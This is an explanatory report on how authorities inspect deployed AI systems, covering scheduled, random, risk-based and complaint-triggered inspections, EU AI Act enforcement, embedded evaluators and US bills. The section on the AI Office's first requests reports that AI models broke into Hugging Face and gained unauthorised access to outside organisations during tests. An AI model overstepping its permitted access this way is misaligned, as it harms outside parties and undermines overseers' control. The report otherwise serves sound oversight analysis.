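# Scheduled and complaint-triggered inspections of deployed AI systems

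## The choices that make up an inspection regime

An inspection regime is the set of rules by which a public authority decides whom to examine, when, and how closely. Governments run such regimes for factories, nursing homes, schools and tax returns. *Article 74* of the EU's AI Act extends the Union's rules for checking products on the market to artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD's guide for governments, *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), uses the term "inspection" for any check by authorised officials, whether of products, premises, activities or documents, so an inspection need not involve a visit. For AI, an inspection is an examination of a system, or of the organisation operating it, by or on behalf of a body with authority over it.

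A hypothetical city agency has staff for 100 inspections a year and must choose which of the 1,000 AI systems in use on its territory to inspect. The agency has received three complaints about one of them, a hospital's tool for screening job applications. Nobody has ever complained about another, which scores benefit claims for likely fraud. Forty more are the same chatbot, which one company has sold to forty housing associations.

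One difficulty is deciding whom to inspect. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The hospital is a deployer, and the software company that sold it the tool is a provider. One inspection of the chatbot's provider might expose a fault that all forty housing associations share, but it would not reveal whether anyone at a given association reads the conversations in which tenants report a gas leak.

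"Audit" is a looser term than "inspection." *Algorithmic audit*, from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, uses it for reviews by regulators, a company's own contractors and outside researchers. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, distinguishes a bias audit, a narrow test for bias, from a regulatory inspection, a broad examination of whether a system complies with regulation or norms. An audit that a public authority conducts or commissions is effectively the same as an inspection.

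### Five separate choices

An authority makes five choices about inspections: what triggers them, how to select targets, when to inspect, how much notice to give, and how thoroughly to investigate. Settling one leaves the others largely open, but people often argue as if the only options were to wait for complaints or inspect everyone regularly.

A complaint-triggered inspection begins because an affected person, a worker, a competitor or a whistleblower has reported a problem. A scheduled inspection begins under the authority's own plan, without a complaint. The distinction matters a good deal for AI because of hidden harm, which is harm or a violation that the people affected cannot recognise from their own experience. For example, an applicant whom the hospital's tool wrongly rejects gets the same polite refusal as one who is fairly rejected.

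Scheduled inspections differ in how the authority picks its targets. It can examine every system at roughly fixed intervals (periodic inspection). It can choose systems by a draw in which each has a known chance of being picked (random selection). Or it can inspect the systems where it predicts the most violations or harm, or where it predicts an inspection would prevent the most (risk-based targeting). Those predictions can favor different systems. The OECD warns in its toolkit on inspections that high risk is very different from a high likelihood of violation, since risk also depends on how severe the consequences would be. The housing chatbot may well fail to tell tenants that they are talking to a machine, a likely violation with modest consequences. The fraud-scoring model may have only a small chance of a serious error, but that error could stop hundreds of families' benefits. If the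 benefits office is about to replace that model anyway, inspecting it would prevent little, however high the risk.

Agencies also have to choose which complaints to follow up with an inspection, since an agency that receives 400 cannot inspect after every one. The OECD advises against a policy of "one complaint, one inspection" and recommends that authorities weigh the credibility of the complaint, the seriousness of the alleged risk and the operator's record. The European Union's regulation on market surveillance (the checking of products on the market) treats consumer complaints as one of several factors in deciding what to check (European Union, 2024). A complaint can therefore count towards a risk ranking without triggering an inspection by itself.

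Timing is easiest to describe with the inspection hazard, the chance of an inspection in a given year, given the time since the last one. If T is the number of years between inspections, the hazard in year t is P(T = t | T ≥ t). Suppose the agency inspects its 1,000 systems in a fixed ten-year rotation. Each system's hazard is 0 for nine years and 1 in the tenth. If the agency instead draws 100 systems by lot every January, the hazard is 10 per cent every year, no matter how recent the last inspection was. Systems average one inspection per decade under both schemes, but under the lottery about 35 per cent of them (0.9¹⁰) would go uninspected in a given decade.

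The timing of an inspection and the notice given of it are separate choices. An unannounced inspection comes without advance notice, but the inspected party may still guess the date. For example, the eCFR's *Survey and Certification of Long-Term Care Facilities*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires state inspectors to carry out a standard survey of each nursing home no more than 15 months after the previous one, with a statewide average interval of 12 months or less. These surveys are unannounced, and anyone who tips off a home faces a penalty of up to $2,000, a ceiling that the government adjusts annually. But a manager whose home has gone 14 months without a survey can work out that one must come within weeks. For agencies that provide health care in people's homes, the eCFR's *Unannounced surveys* rule also requires the timing to be as unpredictable as possible.

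A complaint-triggered check can come with full notice. When a worker complains to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and the case does not meet the agency's criteria for a visit, officials telephone the employer, describe the alleged hazard and follow up in writing. The employer has five days to reply with its findings and any action it has taken. If the reply is adequate, OSHA generally does not visit, although a dissatisfied complainant can ask it to. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* calls this process an "inquiry" and reserves "inspection" for on-site examinations. In the OECD's wider sense both are inspections, though an inquiry is much shallower. In its guidance for employers, OSHA warns them to expect no advance notice if it decides to visit after such an exchange.

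There can be good reasons to give notice. An older OSHA booklet allows it, usually less than 24 hours ahead, when particular people must be present or the inspection needs special preparation. For an AI system, one of those people may be the engineer who knows how to extract its records. At the other extreme, EU market surveillance authorities can acquire product samples under a cover identity, and for AI systems they can use that power remotely. An inspector might sign up to a service as an ordinary customer, so that the operator does not know an inspection is under way.

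The last choice is how thorough each inspection should be. US nursing-home inspectors have an abbreviated survey, which they can use for complaints, and a standard survey. If a standard survey reveals substandard care, an extended survey must follow within 14 days. The city agency could use similar levels. If a full inspection takes as much staff time as ten document checks, the agency could replace 50 of its 100 full inspections with document checks of 500 other systems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many violations can be found from documents alone.

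### What an inspection is for

Inspections can find violations, get them corrected, and deter future ones. Specific deterrence is the change in behaviour among parties that inspectors have already examined. General deterrence is the change among parties that only face the chance of an inspection, and its strength depends on how likely they think they are to be caught and on what would follow. The authority can also learn from inspections how common violations are, which it needs to know to decide whether 100 inspections a year is far too few or more than enough.

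A regime that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. Suppose 200 of the city's 1,000 systems break a rule and an inspection always reveals the breach. If the agency picks 100 systems to inspect at random, it will find about 20 breaches. It can also estimate that 20 per cent of all systems are in breach, give or take about 7 percentage points. Now suppose it has a good method of ranking systems by how likely they are to be in breach, and inspects the top 100. It might find 60 breaches and so correct three times as many. But the 60 per cent describes only the systems it chose. The true rate among the other 900 is about 16 per cent (140 out of 900), and the agency cannot work that out from what it found.

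The EU's market surveillance regulation requires authorities to choose their checks by risk. It also requires each member state's national strategy to include the available information on how often products break the rules, taking those checks into account. If the targeting works, an unadjusted count from the checks will overstate how common non-compliance is.

The effect on deterrence is harder to predict. Operators near the top of a risk ranking have a strong reason to comply, but those who can tell that they are near the bottom have little to fear. Operators whose systems do hidden harm likewise have little to fear from an agency that acts only on complaints. The OECD's toolkit recommends basing most inspections on risk, but it also allows a minimum frequency to keep supervision credible and occasional visits just to give the regulator insight into a market or a firm.

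Advance notice can also help an inspection achieve one purpose while hindering another. An operator with two weeks' warning may repair its faulty record-keeping before the inspectors arrive. This corrects the problem with little effort from the agency, but it gives the inspectors a more favorable view of the operator than they would have had on an ordinary day.

An inspection does not always reveal a breach. US federal officials conduct validation surveys of nursing homes within two months of a state survey to monitor how well the state's inspectors perform. Without a check like this, it is hard to tell whether an authority reports few violations because operators comply or because its inspectors miss breaches.

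### What there is to inspect

A restaurant inspector looks at the kitchen, but it is less obvious where to look when inspecting the hospital's screening tool, and the evidence is spread between the hospital and its supplier. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines "auditability" as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed, and traces much of the difficulty of assessing systems to patchy documentation and poor logging.

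Inspectors usually start by reading the technical description, the test results and the account of what data the developers used. These documents take little effort to read and show what the provider believed about the system when they were written. Article 74 of the AI Act also lets EU authorities demand the data sets behind a high-risk system, meaning one in a category that the Act regulates most strictly. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for such systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

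How much an inspector can learn from a system's decision logs, its records of individual cases, depends on what the provider chose to record long before the inspection. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist for hiring systems, covers whether the logs hold only metadata, such as the time and the model version, or the full content of each case. An inspector with only metadata could establish that the tool scored 4,000 applicants in March, but not whether it scored the women lower. The checklist also covers whether the logs capture calls to outside AI components, since a hiring tool may pass each application to another company's model and merely relay the answer.

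Inspectors can also test live outputs, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) surveys six methods for inspecting social media platforms. One is reading the code. The other five work from the outside: surveying users, scraping public pages, querying the system through its programming interface, creating "sock-puppet" accounts for invented users, and collecting data from real ones. Inspectors need the right version of the system for any method. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, lists access to the deployed version with all its safety measures in place, because a laboratory version may behave differently.

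Inspectors may also examine the model itself, including its weights, the numbers that are set by training and determine its behaviour. Specialists call an examination with this kind of access "white-box", one that can only try inputs and observe outputs "black-box", and anything in between "grey-box". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places regulators between grey and white. Under EU law, authorities can obtain source code only if they need it to assess a high-risk system's compliance and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

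The operator's procedures can matter as much as any of this. The hospital's policy may be that the tool only advises and a recruiter decides. But if recruiters never open applications with low scores, the tool is in effect rejecting those applicants. No test of the model would reveal that, so inspectors have to interview staff and read their messages. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes approval emails and escalation threads among the records an auditor might see. For systems that a city buys for its public spaces, *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that the contract guarantee access to documents, data, models, logs and named staff. It also proposes extending the right of review to suppliers whose work is material to the system.

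### Systems that change after the inspection

A building that passes inspection in May is much the same in June, barring accidents or building work, but the provider of an AI system can replace the model overnight for all forty housing associations without visibly changing their websites. The inspectors' findings from May apply only to the version they examined.

A system's behaviour can also change when nobody has touched the software. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an essay on AI in government, gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may perform poorly on claims involving long COVID. Applicants also adapt. Once they learn which phrases the hospital's tool rewards, it receives a different pool of applications from the one its developers tested it on.

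An inspector with full logs and an archived copy of the model can reconstruct what an AI system did last March, and to whom, whereas a restaurant inspector can't go back to see a kitchen as it was then. The same essay recommends version control and a change log, so that auditors can relate a system's current behaviour to older documentation. Without them, an agency following up a complaint from March may examine a different version of the system from the one that prompted the complaint.

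State inspectors may survey a nursing home within 60 days of a change of owner, management firm, administrator or director of nursing, to see whether care has declined. An AI agency could likewise reinspect a system after a new model version, but with 100 inspections a year it could not do so for every update, so it would need a threshold. One candidate is the AI Act's definition of "substantial modification", which covers a change that the provider's original compliance assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A new model that turned the housing chatbot into a tool for ranking tenants would qualify. The disability model would not, because the claimants changed while the model stayed the same.

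## What prompts inspections of AI systems today

In the European Union, which authority may inspect an AI system depends largely on who built its underlying model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies often build products on them. National authorities supervise most of the AI systems that hospitals, landlords and councils use.

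If the company that sells the housing chatbot rents its model from a large AI developer, the AI Office can examine the model, while a national authority examines the chatbot. If the developer sold the chatbot itself, the AI Office would normally supervise both. Article 75 of the AI Act gives the office sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The first category has exceptions, including critical infrastructure and systems that police forces or banks provide.

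### Powers over general-purpose models

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks". These are risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or the loss of human control over an AI system.

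The AI Office's least intrusive power is the request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The Commission does not need a complaint or an incident before making one. Recital 162, in the Act's preamble, describes investigations that the office opens on its own initiative, after its own monitoring, or at the request of national authorities. The Act does not require the office to review each provider at set intervals.

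*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on only two grounds, and only after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The first ground is that the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance. The second is an investigation of systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Only the first ground applies to less advanced models, so a provider of such a model may never have it tested if its paperwork is complete and reassuring.

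An alert from the panel is a little like a complaint, but it comes from specialists who need not have been harmed themselves. Under *Article 90*, the panel may issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, from the Commission regulation that set up the panel, requires a majority of the panel's members, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. The panel first met in the summer of 2026.

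Once an evaluation begins, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows the Commission to request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at every level available to the provider's own employees. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with the provider in the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

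The provider gets notice of an evaluation, because the Commission has to request access and set a deadline. However, the Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, including the questions they ask, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

If the Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* lets it request corrective measures or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million.

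### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has confirmed that it wrote to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to an AFP report in The Star (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

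Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, describes two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The safety questions went to an unstated number of providers, including some developers of the most advanced models. They covered protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

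The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. This form of risk-based targeting takes little effort, since anyone can see that a summary is missing, but it would not catch a company that publishes a complete but false one. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not get a safety request because the office had already been in close contact with them. The office seems to have been filling gaps in its knowledge, in part because companies had been slow to volunteer information. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official said in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones were forthcoming.

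Incidents also played a part, though accounts differ on how large. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, during security testing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. The AFP story links the requests only loosely to the summer's incidents, but Euronews reported on 14 October that the office had sent both companies requests about them after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The incident-tracking site Bot Mutiny relays the Euronews report in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether these requests were the August letters or new ones.

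Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the two cases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model may cause difficulty because it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An authority whose powers begin at release could be unable to inspect a model that has already done damage in a laboratory test.

Providers of AI models must answer the August letters, even though the letters are titled "Simple request for information". In its rules on AI systems, the Act uses "simple request" for one that the company need not answer, but Article 91, which covers models, has no such option. If a provider does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, Euractiv reports.

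The AI Office is small for this work. It has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official interviewed for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). If all 72 did nothing but read replies from 30 companies, there would be just over two per company. A proposal to add 38 posts, which *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported as an expansion already under way, depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

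Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She warned against ignoring biological risks, for example, just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. With so few staff, though, each new incident takes time from the people who would have to look for unreported problems.

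### Who can complain to the AI Office

The office runs three separate channels for reports from outside, and the one open to everybody does not cover the duties of model providers.

Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but only for AI systems that the Commission's AI Office alone supervises. Complainants have to give their names. They cannot use the form to report breaches of the rules for providers of general-purpose models, including the duty to assess systemic risks. The office also rejects complaints about systems that national authorities supervise, though it can pass them on if the complainant agrees.

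Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about the model rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to show that they qualify and to give enough detail for the office to assess the alleged breach. For example, the chatbot's seller could report that its supplier had withheld technical information. This channel is not anonymous either. The office promises confidentiality, but a company that depends on its supplier may still hesitate to complain, especially if the supplier could guess who had done so.

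People with a professional connection to an AI provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders, can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool that opened in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). These insiders are more likely than outsiders to know about a skipped safety test or a false document. A user who only suspects that a model is unsafe has no formal way to complain to the AI Office.

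When a complaint concerns an AI system that the office oversees, the office can inspect remotely or on site under Article 75a, which was added to the Act in 2026. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms or records, with help from the police if necessary. Some national laws require a judge's approval first.

The office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, and it must notify the company when it opens one. But it can use its powers before then, on its own initiative or after a complaint, so an early inspection can still come as a surprise. National authorities can also ask it to look into a system. The office must take the request seriously and say within four months whether it will act. Some of the procedure is still unsettled. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk,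 commented on draft rules for these cases in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

### National authorities and the delayed rules

The authorities that would inspect the hospital's tool work under the European Union's general regulation on market surveillance, which also covers toys and electrical goods. Article 11 of that regulation lists what they must take into account when deciding which checks to make:

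- possible hazards and breaches associated with the product, and how often they occur on the market
- the activities under the company's control
- the company's past record of breaches
- risk profiles from the authorities that control products at the border, where relevant
- complaints from consumers, and information from other authorities, companies, the media and other sources

Several of these factors currently work poorly for AI. A new provider has no record of breaches, and customs officers do not see software that arrives over the internet. Authorities therefore rely more on known hazards and complaints, which are of little use against kinds of harm that nobody has noticed yet.

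Article 11 does not require random checks. It calls for physical and laboratory checks "based on adequate samples", but an adequate sample need not be random. Authorities must "follow a risk-based approach", which would make it awkward to choose every check at random, though a small random component might be easier to defend as a way of learning where the risks are. The article also sets no general inspection interval. The Commission can set how often authorities must check a category of product, but only where there have been continuing specific risks or serious breaches.

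Article 14 of the same regulation gives national authorities the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections and to start investigations on their own initiative. Under the AI Act, they may also inspect AI systems remotely without notice, according to the version of Article 74 that the Future of Life Institute publishes. A member state can require court approval for some of these powers.

For now, the authorities have little to enforce against high-risk AI systems, because the EU postponed the rules for them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for hiring tools, credit scoring and similar uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

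Until then, an inspector could check whether the hospital's tool uses a practice the Act bans, such as emotion recognition in the workplace, but not whether it meets the Act's standards for a hiring system. Since August 2026, however, the housing chatbot's provider has had to make sure that tenants know they are talking to a machine, which an inspector can check in a minute by opening a chat. Enforcement can therefore begin with a breach that is easy to see, while the applicant whom the hospital's tool wrongly rejects has to wait for the rules on high-risk systems to take effect.

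Many member states have also been slow to set up their enforcement authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of the single contact point for their market surveillance authorities, which was due by August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. This count is an imperfect measure, since a country may have chosen its authorities without notifying the Commission, and one that has notified it may still have no trained inspectors. Even in August, the Commission was warning that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities.

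### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires every platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Size alone triggers this requirement, so no complaint, incident or risk score is necessary.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, and must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. An auditor is ineligible if it sold the company certain other services in the year before the audit, or if it has audited the company for more than ten years in a row. An audit ends in a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to report what it has done about them or explain why it has not followed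 them.

These annual audits of large platforms are compulsory, but the auditor works for the company rather than a public authority, so they are not inspections. The Commission receives the reports and can open a separate investigation at any time. Help Net Security reports, for example, that in January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform.

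Such a scheme is feasible because it covers only a small group of very large companies. The AI Act could have adopted a similar rule for the few providers of the most advanced models, but it lets the AI Office decide when to inspect them. Full yearly audits of the thousands of organisations that use AI would be much harder to staff.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

An authority that visits once a year may miss everything that happens between visits. In late 2026, two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them under ongoing, voluntary arrangements.

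Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, would have access much like employees'. The company compared them to resident bank examiners, the officials regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

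OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An evaluator who is there every week has a good chance of noticing when a company changes a model or drops a safety check, and the company has no inspection date to prepare for. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of one-off software inspections. However, METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and cannot order it to do anything, whereas a bank examiner answers to a public authority with legal powers over the bank.

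The limits on publication matter because the public and regulators mostly see what the evaluators can publish. A redaction may protect a real trade secret, or it may remove evidence an outside reader needs to check the conclusion. Evaluators inside a developer also see little of how its customers use the model, so they would not discover that the hospital's recruiters never open low-scoring applications.

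### Bills before the US Congress

Some local rules already exist, such as New York City's law on hiring software, which the city enforces mainly in response to complaints. Congress is considering whether to give the federal government inspection powers too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

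Federal proposals differ in when an evaluation would matter most. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a company would trigger an evaluation by seeking to release one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would turn the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI into something much closer to bank supervision, though most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have less to measure a company against.

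Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill in September. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). As of October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on it.

The table compares the European regimes, the voluntary arrangements and two of the American proposals.

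| Regime | What can start an examination | How it selects targets | Notice | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, general-purpose models | Own initiative, monitoring, panel alert, downstream complaint, whistleblower | Office's discretion; so far, missing information and incidents | Written request with a deadline | Documents first; then up to weights, code and employee-level access |
| AI Office, AI systems in its charge | Own initiative, public complaint, whistleblower, request from a national authority | Office's discretion; formal investigation needs reasonable suspicion | Can be unannounced; notice when a formal investigation opens | Premises, data, staff and the system itself |
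| National market surveillance authorities | Own initiative, complaints, other information | Risk-based, using five factors; no duty to check at random | Can be unannounced, on site or remote | Documents, data, premises; source code as a last resort |
| Digital Services Act audits | The calendar, at least yearly | Every platform or search engine above the size threshold | Full: the company hires the auditor | All relevant data and premises |
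| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuous presence | The company volunteers and chooses the evaluators | None for individual checks | From an agreed scope to employee-like access; the company can redact reports |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A company's plan to release a model | Advanced models | Full: the company seeks approval | Government evaluation before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Continuous presence | Companies developing frontier AI | None for individual checks | Government evaluators inside the company |

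## Complaints as the trigger

Almost every authority accepts complaints, and some rely on little else to decide whom to inspect. The classic defence of this approach comes from political science. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to make so little effort to supervise federal agencies. A legislature can use "police patrols", examining a sample of what agencies do to look for violations, or "fire alarms", setting up procedures for citizens and organised groups to report problems and responding to those reports. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, and that this preference had been mistaken for neglect.

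They wrote about politicians supervising officials, but much of their reasoning also applies to officials supervising companies. It starts with the information that users have and inspectors may lack. A tenant who reports a gas leak to the housing chatbot and gets a reply about bin collections knows straight away that something is wrong. An inspector who tests the chatbot for a day might never try reporting a gas leak.

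Complaints also shift some of the work of monitoring from the agency to users. The city agency can afford 100 inspections a year, while thousands of tenants use the chatbot at no expense to the agency. Complaints also steer inspectors towards what people care about, because few people bother to complain about something that does not matter to them. An inspector on a scheduled visit, by contrast, may spend a week on missing paperwork that has hurt nobody.

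Restaurants provide some support for this. In *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas compared online reviews with New York City's hygiene inspections. The reviews were more informative about pests and food temperature, which diners experience directly, than about the other things inspectors check. There was also suggestive evidence that restaurants more exposed to reviews were cleaner in the respects that reviewers could judge. Farronato still concluded that reviews cannot fully replace inspections, according to INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?*

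One complaint can also protect many people. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces many of the city's labour laws. When a worker complains, the department looks for violations across the employer's whole workforce and for breaches of other labour laws, according to a council hearing summary by citymeetings.nyc, *How often does the agency initiate investigations without a complaint being filed?* (2024).

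### The steps between a harm and an inspection

The argument for relying on complaints has four premises:

1. People notice when a system harms them.
2. They know which authority to tell.
3. They expect a benefit from telling it that outweighs the trouble and the risk.
4. The authority receives the complaint and acts on it competently.

If all four conditions hold, an authority can learn of most serious harms without looking for them. The first condition fails whenever an AI system's harm is hidden, and the other three can fail even when the harm is obvious.

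Losses compound from step to step. If half the people who reach each of the four steps get past it, about 6 per cent of those harmed (0.5⁴) will make a complaint that the authority acts on. That may still be enough, because the authority does not need to hear from everyone. If each of n people independently has a chance p of making a successful complaint, the chance of at least one successful complaint is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises quickly with n.

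### Who complains, and about whom

Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed US workers in shops and food service and found that 38 per cent had experienced a violation of labour standards. Of those who had, 26.5 per cent complained, mainly to their own managers, and only 1.4 per cent told a state or federal agency, which is about five in every 1,000 workers surveyed.

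If each underpaid worker has a 1.4 per cent chance (p) of reporting to the government, an employer that underpays 100 workers has about a 76 per cent chance of being reported at least once, compared with 13 per cent for an employer that underpays ten. Workers talk to each other, so their decisions are not independent, but complaints probably still expose large-scale violations better than small ones. This should help expose violations by AI systems, since one hiring tool may screen thousands of applicants. It does not help if p is close to zero for all of them for the same reason, such as not knowing that the tool exists.

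Weil and colleagues link workers' silence to fear of retaliation. More than 22 per cent of American workers say they would not report unsafe conditions for that reason, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024). An applicant rejected by a hospital has no job to lose by complaining, though she may want to apply there again.

The applicant also has little to gain from complaining. In an earlier paper, Weil described workplace regulation as a public goods problem, in which the person who complains bears the burden while everyone at the workplace shares the benefit. If she spends an evening writing a complaint about the hospital's tool, she may improve it for next year's applicants, but she is unlikely to get the job.

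Low complaint rates are a bigger problem if the complaints don't come from the worst workplaces. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared complaints with compliance under the main US laws on wages and workplace safety. Complaint rates varied widely between industries, but compliance explained relatively little of the complaint activity. An agency that follows complaints may therefore send its inspectors to the industries where workers are most willing to complain, which may not be the ones that break the law most.

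It is hard to tell a place with few problems from a place where few people report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two by using duplicate reports to city hotlines. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there. The number of further reports before the city responds then indicates how readily people in that area report. In its simplest form, the estimate of the reporting rate is

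λ = (further reports) ÷ (total time between first report and response).

Suppose ten fallen trees attract 20 further reports over a combined 100 days. Each tree then attracts an average of 0.2 reports a day, so the average wait before anyone reports a fallen tree is 1/0.2 = 5 days. This assumes that reports of a given problem arrive at a steady rate.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to reports about street trees in New York and to reports about street and water problems in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster in Manhattan, where residents were richer, more educated and more often white, and where the population was denser. People also reported hazardous problems faster than minor ones, as the fire-alarm argument predicts. Complaints therefore directed the city towards hazards, but also towards the neighbourhoods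 that reported faster.

Complaints can also be unfair to the businesses they name. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho (2019) studied proposals to use consumer complaints to choose restaurants for inspection. In Food Safety News (2019), they described matching more than 77,000 New York inspections with food poisoning calls to the city's hotline. Asian restaurants drew more complaints than others with the same inspection score. They found the same pattern in online reviews in the Seattle area. Customers tend to blame the last meal they ate, although food poisoning usually takes days to develop, which leaves room for prejudice about which kitchens are dirty.

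Ho found that using social media to target inspections would shift enforcement away from minority and immigrant areas. Complaints can be biased in two separate ways, by which businesses people blame and by which people post, so an Asian restaurant might get too many inspections while a neighbourhood with few reviewers gets too few. Altenburger and Ho tested a statistical correction for bias in which businesses people blame, and found that it may work poorly when the data for the two groups look very different. Complaints about AI could be similarly biased if people complain more about a clumsy chatbot than about a fluent one that gives worse advice.

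### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City relies on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of the automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

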